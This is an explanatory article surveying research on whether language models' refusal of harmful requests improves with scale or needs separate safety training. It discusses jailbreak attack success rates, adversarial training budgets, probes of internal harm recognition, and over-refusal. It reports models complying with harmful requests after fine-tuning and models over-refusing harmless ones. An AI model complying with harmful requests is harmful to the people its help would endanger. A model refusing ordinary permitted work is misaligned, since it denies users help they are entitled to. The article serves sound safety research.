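# Does refusal of harmful requests improve with model scale, or must it be paid for separately?

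## What "scale" and "safety training" mean, and three possible answers

Language models are programs that produce text. The companies that build them train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a robbery or a weapon, but this training works imperfectly. Meanwhile, models have grown much larger and more capable, which raises the question of whether refusal improves with size or whether developers have to work on it separately.

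The answer affects how developers should budget for safety. If refusal improves with size, a developer can rely on the next, larger model to refuse more harmful requests and spend the safety money elsewhere. If it does not, a larger model with the same safety budget will refuse no more often than its predecessor, and it can reveal more dangerous information. The answer also affects how much credit a company deserves for announcing a safer model, since companies can present gains in general ability as gains in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing" in their paper's title.

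### One request, three models

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. All later training is called post-training. For example, developers may show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model decline harmful requests or handle them safely.

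"Scale" means the size of a model and of its training run. It can be measured by the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Where no compute figure is public, Ren and colleagues estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a small model trained on a lot of text can have used more compute than a larger one trained on little. Neither measure is the same as capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, rather than from size alone. A study can therefore show that more capable models refuse better without showing that larger ones do.

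Given a request for instructions on how to rob a bank, a base model might continue the text with dialogue from a thriller or with an answer. It has not been trained to refuse, but base models often do. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three base models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The base models may be partly imitating ChatGPT, whose refusals appear in web text published after its release. LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, but often with a statement that it did not understand or was unable to help. The scoring looked for stock openings such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", which does little to distinguish inability from unwillingness.

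An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer what a user asks, and without safety training it also answers the request for help robbing a bank. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) created a model close to this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, and trained it further on 1,600 harmless examples of instructions with answers. The original model replied to the bank robbery request with "I can't fulfill that request," while the retrained model gave a numbered plan. Both models have eight billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

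### Why a refusal rate says little by itself

A refusal declines the help that a request asks for. Harmful compliance means giving usable help with a harmful request. Over-refusal means declining a harmless one, often because it resembles something harmful: one model would not help a user set up a website for "debatable content" with a focus on free speech. That example comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, who define the two failures as conditional probabilities:

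- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
- harmful compliance rate = P(harmful output | harmful request)

A model that answered every request, harmful or harmless, with "I can't help with that" would refuse 100% of harmful requests. It would also be useless, which only its over-refusal rate would show. The table compares this imaginary model with four real ones that Al Hasan and Biswas tested.

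| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything (imaginary) | 100% | 0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refuses four in ten harmless prompts but complies with more than one in nine harmful ones. Across all 21 models in the audit, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). The four real models in the table each have seven or eight billion parameters, yet their rates of complying with harmful prompts range from under 1% to almost 30%.

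A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, usually made using a jailbreak, that end in harmful compliance. This rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The second key update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of about one half for attackers with ten attempts, and the same rate with only one attempt would indicate weaker safeguards.

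Researchers also have to decide what counts as help. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied fully with 17% of harmful requests and partly with another 4%, so counting only full compliance would lower the reported rate from 21% to 17%. Most researchers leave the decision to an automated judge, a second model that labels each response. Al Hasan and Biswas used two such judges, whose labels agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

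Cao and colleagues give their judges a separate label for incoherent text, which is important when comparing models of different sizes. A small model may be as willing as a larger one to answer a dangerous question but garble its answer so badly that it gives no usable help. Harmful compliance can therefore rise with size even if the inclination to refuse stays the same.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

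A model that answers a harmful request may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and helped anyway. The output looks the same in both cases. This matters for scale because a larger model might understand requests better without being any more inclined to refuse them.

Researchers separate the two by looking inside the model. Cao and colleagues fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They then applied the unchanged probes to 138 versions of those models that they had trained further on harmless data. In 84 of the versions, harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points. The probes worked as well as before in all 84, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. When they read the model's state at the end of the request, they scored a harmful request above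 a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. But just before the answer began, the model's state for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side.

Studies using other methods have also found this gap. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity along a direction associated with refusal. The model then tended to decline harmless instructions, but generally still answered no when asked whether those instructions could cause harm. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), which scored models' written responses, models identified a harm as wrong and then gave guidance on it in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases.

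Models seem to learn to recognize harmful requests largely during pretraining. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), weak classifiers could separate malicious from normal inputs about as well using the internal states of models without safety training as using those of safety-trained models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven base models distinguish five kinds of moral content, although the threshold was low (an accuracy measure above 0.55, where chance is 0.5). Turning recognition into refusal may take little. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes pretrained models that could reject unsafe queries after training on responses without the instructions, once those responses showed when to refuse.

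None of this proves that recognition keeps improving with scale. A probe detects information in a model's activity that the model may not use. Most of the requests are also blatant, and a model of eight billion parameters already has almost no room to improve on those. If size helps recognition, it should help with harder requests, such as those that are ambiguous, disguised, or in unfamiliar languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web and only 43.9% in rare ones. Harmful and harmless requests remained distinguishable inside the models, but the harmful ones registered less strongly. In some settings the separation was weak enough that the models may need better understanding before they can refuse reliably.

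### Three answers

Write H for a model's harmful compliance rate, s for the logarithm of its size and e for the effort its developer put into safety. A crude equation keeps the possible answers apart:

H = a − b·s − c·e − d·(s × e)

The constant a is the starting level, and b, c and d measure the contributions of size, effort and their combination. Over-refusal must be held constant, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score best.

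**Refusal follows scale.** In this answer, b accounts for most of the difference in refusal between models. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the hope that developers can keep enlarging pretraining, add some safety fine-tuning before release, and get models that are substantially harder to misuse. If this is right, larger models should comply with fewer harmful requests at every level of safety training, including none. Models from different developers should also rank roughly by size, with the largest refusing best.

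**Refusal follows safety effort, whatever the scale.** On this view, only c matters, so a graph of harmful compliance against size would show a flat line for each training recipe, at different heights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports this view, concluding that the strength of safeguards appears "determined mostly by the effort and resource invested" in them. Al Hasan and Biswas lean the same way. They found that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families, though they had few generations to compare and the difference was not statistically significant. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports no significant relation, across 17 models, between parameter count and the extra refusal that sensitive cultural questions provoke (rank correlation 0.169, p = 0.517). However, 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and declining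 a sensitive question is different from declining to help with a crime.

**Scale changes how much a given effort achieves.** In this case d matters, and the lines on the graph diverge, nearly flat for models with no safety training and steeper for models with a lot of it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, when they had people attack models of three sizes under four treatments. Only the models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. Scale could also have the opposite effect. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defences have not improved along with it.

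Some changes in refusal fit none of these. When Cao and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general instruction data, its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. The model's size had not changed, and the retraining was not intended to affect its safety.

### Effort outside post-training

e covers more than safety training, because developers also spend on protection at other points. They remove dangerous material from the pretraining corpus, filter the finished model's inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it, and look for jailbreaks to patch. Together with safety training, these measures are called safeguards.

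Data filtering makes a base model an imperfect baseline. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, quoted by commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too*, describes considerable safety filtering of the pretraining data, so a Gemma 2 base model reflects some safety work done before post-training. Safety filters around a finished model can also affect test results. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2% of requests returned a safety filter error instead of an answer. A researcher who downloads a model and runs it privately tests the model alone, while one who uses a company's service also tests whatever the company has added around it.

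### Why comparing released models does not settle the matter

Comparing larger and smaller models on the market is a weak way to distinguish the scale answer from the effort answer, because the developers with the largest models are often the ones that spend most on safety. Under either answer, we would expect the larger models to refuse better.

The overlap is partly deliberate. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger protections on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues. Because the models' capability prompted these protections, a chart of the companies' models over time could show refusal improving as capability grew even if capability did not directly improve refusal.

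The same weakness affects comparisons that seem to count against scale. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest compliance rate, 8%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, had the highest, 38%. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so the result does not show that size makes refusal worse. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that even among the top models on the market, resistance to jailbreaks varies substantially between providers, and between kinds of misuse for the same provider.

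Statisticians would normally handle this by measuring safety effort and adjusting for it. But outsiders know little about how companies train and safeguard their most advanced models, and there is no agreed unit for safety effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the lack of information partly to trade secrets. Researchers who train their own models have an easier time because they can change the size while keeping the safety training fixed, or the reverse.

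## Experiments that change model size and hold safety training constant

Experiments that aim to give every model size the same safety training avoid the main problem with comparing products, but some part of the training usually changes as the model grows. In two large experiments of this kind, from 2022 and 2025, these changes could have produced some of the result.

### Three sizes, four treatments

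In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues, working at Anthropic, took models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and prepared four versions of each:

- The plain version received one sample conversation as a prompt, so that it would reply like an assistant. It had no safety treatment.
- The prompted version received fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- In the selection version (the paper's term is rejection sampling), the prompted model wrote sixteen replies and a separate preference model scored them for harmlessness. Only the two best-scoring replies reached the user.
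- In the RLHF version, the preference model's scores served as the reward during training, so the model learned to write replies that score well.

Selection and RLHF use the same preference model, but selection requires extra computation for every reply, while RLHF requires it only once, before anyone uses the model.

The attackers were 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker tried to get an assistant to produce something harmful in an open-ended conversation, without knowing which version of the assistant it was. At every turn, the assistant gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The largest prompted model received 17,739 of the attacks because the workers' picks from those conversations were used to train the preference model. Most of the other versions received between 1,000 and 3,000.

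Ganguli and colleagues had workers rate the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. They also had the preference model score each reply, and used the worst reply's score for the whole conversation. By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. A prompt with fourteen sample conversations made the assistant no safer than a prompt with one. This surprised the researchers because the fourteen-conversation prompt had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests with fixed questions.

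Selection was the safest treatment overall, and RLHF matched it only at 52 billion parameters. But the selection models tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Evasive replies rarely harm anyone, so picking the least harmful of sixteen replies tends to favour them. Some of selection's advantage may therefore be over-refusal, but the experiment didn't measure how often the same models dodged harmless questions, because all the workers were trying to provoke harm.

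### What else grew with the model

The RLHF trend suggests that scale makes safety training more effective, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's size, because the preference model grew too. The 2.7-billion-parameter assistant was trained with a 2.7-billion-parameter preference model, and the 52-billion-parameter assistant with a 52-billion-parameter one. The larger assistants may have been safer because their preference models were better. Ganguli and colleagues call the pairing arbitrary and point out that a small assistant could be trained with a large preference model, but they didn't test that combination.

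Two pieces of evidence count against the better-teacher explanation, though neither is conclusive. First, selection used the same increasingly large preference models but showed no trend with size, although it was already the safest treatment at the smallest size and so had less room to improve. Second, larger preference models are not always harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports attacks on three reward models (another name for models that score replies) with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better on larger models.

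The choice of measure is a more serious problem. The size trend appeared in the preference model's score, which RLHF had trained the models to maximise, and larger models may simply be better at maximising it. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size in the workers' own ratings, but those ratings are noisy and could have hidden a real trend. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement on how well each had succeeded was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement). Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49.

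About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues' main results held after they adjusted statistically for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the attempted attack and the recruitment platform. But this adjustment can't account for attacks that nobody tried. For example, none of the workers asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming.

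Finally, there were only three model sizes. Thousands of attacks on each RLHF model make its average score fairly precise, but with so few sizes it is hard to tell a steady trend from a single jump or a quirk of one training run.

### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered many more sizes by studying mostly simpler tasks. They used ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which had all learned from the same 300 billion tokens of text. They added Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For six of the seven tasks they turned the models into classifiers, which output a label instead of text:

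- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review on IMDB is positive
- which of two assistant conversations is more helpful
- which of two assistant conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

Automated attacks then altered the inputs to make the classifiers choose the wrong label. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that a model had labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a small model's ordinary mistakes would have looked like successful attacks.

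Size helped a great deal on film reviews, where the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on the word-length task. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were equally inconsistent, with some benefit from size on film reviews and harmlessness but none on spam. None of these classifiers was trained to resist attacks, so the results are evidence against the idea that larger models become robust without such training.

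In the seventh task, refusal, Howe and colleagues used harmful requests to attack Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which Alibaba had already safety-trained. Attack success fell with each increase in model size. They attribute this to larger models learning more from each example of safety training, as in the classifier experiments.

That is plausible, but the refusal result can't confirm it. Howe and colleagues did not do the safety training themselves, and Alibaba has not fully disclosed how it trained the models, so the amount or quality of safety training may differ between sizes. Each model was also tested only on requests it had refused before the attack. The smallest model refused about 56% of the harmful requests and the largest about 98%, so the models faced different sets of requests.

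### Fewer examples, more computation

To see how size affects learning, Howe and colleagues used adversarial training on the classifiers, which means training each model on attacks against itself. In each round they generated 200 new attacked inputs, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

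Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach the same level, so they were more sample-efficient. But they needed more computation overall, because the number of examples fell more slowly than the computation per example rose. Every example passes through the whole model during training, so each one takes about ten times as much computation in a model ten times larger. Finding the attacks also takes more computation in a larger model, since the search has to run the model too.

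Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this by reanalysing the public data for eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, with a method registered in advance. To bring attack success on the spam task down to 10%, a model with N parameters needed:

- examples in proportion to N^−0.42
- compute in proportion to N^0.60

A model ten times larger would therefore need about 38% as many examples but four times as much compute for defence. Pretraining would take ten times as much compute, so defence compute as a share of pretraining compute would fall by more than half. In Canale's data, this share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The same level of protection would be easier to maintain at larger sizes if a developer's safety budget grew in line with pretraining, but a fixed budget would eventually be too small.

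The exponents may overstate the advantage of larger models, because the training changed with size. To keep compute similar across models, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5. They also strengthened the training attacks as training progressed, by increasing the number of search steps. By the third round, a model on the five-round schedule faced attacks with three to four times as many search steps as a model on the sixty-round schedule. Each round may therefore have taught the larger models more because the attacks were stronger. Canale raises this problem and separately analyses the four smallest models, which shared a schedule. The estimated exponent for compute was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be useful.

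Part of the saving may also come from larger models starting out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates, and that larger models that started ahead kept their advantage without extending it. In the equation given earlier, that would be a contribution from size alone (b) more than an increase in what effort achieves (d).

Separate evidence suggests that recognition of harm improves with scale, at least in the form that a probe can read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes probes fitted to 20 base models from five families, using up to a million labelled examples per dataset. As labels were added, the probes' error fell faster in larger models and levelled off at a lower floor. If this holds, a classifier built on a larger model would have better representations of harm to learn from.

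### The price of attack and the price of defence

A larger model that is cheaper to defend, relative to its pretraining, could still lose ground if attackers spend more as well. Howe and colleagues therefore compared the two budgets. For each model they plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input against the compute already spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points fall roughly on a line, which corresponds to:

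A = k × D^m

A is the attacker's compute, D is the defender's, and m is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute would double the compute needed for an attack. In these experiments the slope was below 1 at every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the compute needed for an attack by a factor of only 1.41, and an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often than before.

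The other constant, k, is more encouraging for defenders. As models grew, attackers needed more compute to overcome a given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues raise the possibility that, if this trend continued well beyond 12 billion parameters, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

The defender incurs D only once per model, because adversarial training protects against every later attempt, while the attacker incurs A again for each input. This difference helps a defender facing thousands of minor abuses, but it helps little if a single answer about a dangerous weapon is enough to cause a disaster.

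The balance worsened for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Against a slightly altered attack, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Training did not reliably protect models of any size against a more heavily altered attack. Training on weak attacks lowered the success rate of a stronger attack from above 95% to below 75% in small models but did little for larger ones. In Canale's reanalysis, the stronger attack's success rate never fell to 10% during training for any model trained this way. The type of attack used in training can evidently matter more than model size.

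### From classifiers to refusal

Howe and colleagues chose classification because even their smallest model could identify spam with 98% accuracy, which let them compare models whose sizes differed more than a thousandfold. On the refusal task, only the models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before the attack.

Using classifiers limits these experiments, because flipping a label is a simpler failure than harmful compliance. An attack on a spam filter succeeds if the filter picks the wrong label. To cause harm, a chat model must also write a usable answer, so a larger model might comply less often but do more damage when it does. Classifier experiments can't detect this, because a wrong label from a large model is no worse than one from a small model.

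The results apply more directly to the classifiers that developers place around chat models to catch harmful inputs and outputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), however, the smaller versions of two released safety classifiers were about 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the larger versions. The smaller and larger versions may have been trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

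For refusal, the classifier experiments suggest only that increasing model size does not reliably improve resistance to attacks without training against them, and that larger models need fewer examples in such training. The exponents and the balance between attack and defence are specific to particular tasks, attacks and training methods, and there is no good reason to assume they are the same for chat models.

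### The same safety recipe on chat models

More recent experiments have tested refusal directly. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied one public safety-training recipe to models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained three models on the same data and post-trained each one four times, giving twelve final models. On 3,212 jailbreak prompts, the 150-million-parameter models failed to refuse 78.4% of the time, the 300-million models 70.3% and the 1-billion models 49.1%.

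This is some of the cleanest evidence that size helps when safety training stays the same. Chance differences between training runs are too small to explain the improvement, since the twelve largest models all had failure rates between 46% and 51%. Pretraining data also had a sizeable effect. When Chang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 25 text collections, the average failure rate ranged from 46% to 66%, so a poor choice of data could cancel most of the benefit of increasing model size from 300 million parameters.

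A model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help, though, and how often this happens may depend on its size. Correcting for the automated judge's errors cut the rate for the largest models by about half, to roughly 26%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that scores for refusal and harmfulness agree less in smaller models. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training, possibly because the answers were less coherent. Chang and colleagues excluded responses that repeated themselves or echoed the prompt, but a fluent answer can still be useless, so the smallest models may have been less dangerous than a 78% failure rate implies.

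In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained five larger models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 safety examples. DeepSeek had made these reasoning models by training open models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate its R1 system. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for three of the five, both averaged over four benchmarks and on the one benchmark made up of jailbreaks.

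| Underlying model | Average before | Average after | Jailbreaks before | Jailbreaks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 53.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 53.2 | 92.8 |

Before the safety training, larger models gave more safe responses on average, but training made far more difference than size. The smallest model gave safe responses 90.3% of the time after training, compared with 64.5% for a 14-billion-parameter model before training.

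Whether model size changed the effect of safety training depends on how the effect is measured. In percentage points, the smaller Qwen model gained more (54.5 against 47.9), but it also had more room to improve, since it started at 36% safe responses and the larger model started at 45%. Training multiplied the odds of a safe response (safe responses per unsafe response) by about 17 for both models. By that measure, size and training each helped, and neither changed the effect of the other.

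The jailbreak columns look more like the pattern in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment. They show no trend across model sizes before safety training and a rising one after it. But the evidence is thin. After training, the two Qwen models differ by only seven prompts out of 250. The larger increase is to the Llama model, which differs from the Qwen models in more than size.

An overall safety score can also obscure the separate effects of size and training. *StepSafe* (2026) studies a model that decides when to intervene for safety during a task with several steps. Training a 4-billion-parameter model raised the overall score by 24.5 points, while doubling the size of an untrained model raised it by only 7.4. But doubling the size reduced attack success more, from 33.3% to 22.7%, compared with 27.6% after training the smaller model. Training mostly improved usefulness, which rose from 64.1%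 to 80.0% and barely changed with size.

*RealSafe-R1* (2025), which also safety-trained several sizes of DeepSeek's reasoning models, reports that larger models tended to refuse less, with or without the safety training. This would contradict the results from Chang and colleagues if it applied only to harmful requests. But the safety training raised refusals of both safe and unsafe requests, so the lower refusal rate in larger models could partly reflect better judgement about harmless ones. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) found that larger models made fewer false refusals after the same fine-tuning, which taught models to reflect on a request before declining it. A typical false refusal is declining to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", which contains a violent verb but is about stopping a computer program.

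None of these experiments covers a wide range of sizes with an identical recipe and many repeated runs. Canale came closest in a second study, using Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but the study measured behaviours other than refusal and dropped jailbreaks before the main experiment. In one test, Canale trained models not to choose answers that favoured power-seeking, wealth-seeking or self-preservation. Larger models needed fewer examples, and the compute required grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. The advantage shrank towards the top of the range, where the estimated exponent was about 1, with a wide margin of error. An exponent of 1 means that a larger model needs as many examples as a smaller one. If refusal follows the same pattern, experiments on small models will overstate how much further scaling reduces the number of examples needed.

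## Experiments that change safety training and hold the model constant

The reverse experiment keeps the model the same and changes its safety training. Any difference in refusal must then come from the training or from chance. Such experiments can show how much a given amount of data or computation increases refusal of harmful requests, and how many more harmless requests the model refuses as a result.

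### How developers train a model to refuse

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the process that Anthropic used for its early assistants. It has three steps:

1. Collect paired responses. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two replies at every turn. In some conversations they asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harm and picked the more harmful one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.
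2. Train a preference model. This second model gives each reply a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which reply people would prefer: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
3. Apply reinforcement learning. The assistant replies to about half a million prompts, the preference model scores the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A small penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point.

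Many later experiments use simpler methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, such as refusals of harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate preference model.

Bai and colleagues trained some models on the helpfulness comparisons alone to see what the harm comparisons added. Crowdworkers found it far easier to get harmful replies from these models than from models trained on both. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), reports that a helpful-only model became more harmful as training went on, probably because it grew more willing to assist with dangerous tasks.

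Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply. The conflict was smaller in larger preference models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harm comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The assistants could become too cautious. Early in the project, many of them recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the comparison data. Because workers had picked the more harmful reply, the assistants learned what to avoid but rarely saw a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. Using more helpfulness prompts in the third step partly solved the problem.

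Small models also lost some general ability. Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the small ones did worse after training on standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better without examples in the prompt, and about as well as before with them. Small and large models differed in the same way on programming tests.

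Larger models may therefore lose less capability from safety training, which would be a benefit of scale even if scale didn't improve refusal itself. But the training covered helpfulness as well as harm, so the benchmark results don't isolate the effect of the harm comparisons. Nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better.

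### Replacing human judgements of harm

Collecting tens of thousands of human judgements is expensive, and *Constitutional AI* describes a way to have a model make the judgements about harm. The researchers wrote 16 principles. They had a helpful-only assistant answer prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, criticise each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This model wrote pairs of replies, and another model picked the reply in each pair that better fitted a principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harm, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The remaining steps were the same as before.

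Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm. The models also almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that." Some of their lead may come from new instructions telling the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were harmless. The people who made the older judgements had rewarded evasions. Too much training also brought back a version of the earlier problem, as the models put phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to provocative prompts.

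Scale helps with this method because larger models are better at identifying harm. On 438 test comparisons, the trend suggested that models with somewhat more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. If so, safety training needs fewer human judgements as models become more capable, though a developer still has to choose the principles and run the training.

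### How much data refusal takes

A few harmful examples can sometimes make up for a large difference in model size. Bai and colleagues tested how well a model's internal activity separates harmful prompts from ordinary requests for help. Without any harmful examples, their best detector, built on the 52-billion-parameter model, ranked the two correctly about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, a detector built on a model 4,000 times smaller reached 86%. Size still helped, since the detector built on the large model reached 94% with the same ten examples.

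That experiment measured only detection, but *Llama 2* (2023) tested how the amount of safety data affects a model's answers. Meta trained six versions of one pretrained model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose, the worst answers gradually disappeared, and the average helpfulness score stayed level.

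However, false refusals became more common. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". The safety scores should be read with some caution, because they came from a model whose scores Meta had also used as a training reward. The trend across model sizes that Ganguli and colleagues found had the same weakness.

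Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of responses. Attack success fell as the number of pairs grew, and filtering the data so that every pair had one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response gave stronger results. Larger sets generally meant more computation, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. They used a separate judge to evaluate responses, and it agreed with a researcher's labels on 98.6% of 624 responses.

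In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,406 filtered pairs each. Average attack success fell from 41.1% to 2.7% under one jailbreak and from 28.8% to 1.7% under another. Over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%.

Adding safety data can stop helping after a point. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) distinguishes openly harmful requests from those whose harm is implicit. More examples of open harm kept improving safety on open requests, but safety on implicit ones levelled off. Adding more than about 3,000 examples of implicit harm made little further difference. A mix of 10,000 open and 3,000 implicit examples gave strong results, while larger amounts made the model less helpful.

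The amount of harmless data also matters. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters on a fixed set of 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and varied the share of general instruction data from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at the lowest share to 5.9% at a share of 50%, then rose to 11.8%. The model refused every harmful prompt at shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher shares. Each result comes from one training run and a test with only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so the final rise in over-refusal is a difference of two prompts.

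Menezes and colleagues' finished model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts, compared with roughly 1% to 3% before safety training, and its over-refusal rate was 9.2%. Tucano-2b4, a Portuguese model with 2.4 billion parameters and 17 times the pretraining compute, refused only 14.7% of the same harmful prompts. The smaller model does about as well as guessing on Brazilian multiple-choice exams, so a model evidently needs little general ability to refuse blatant requests if it has been trained to.

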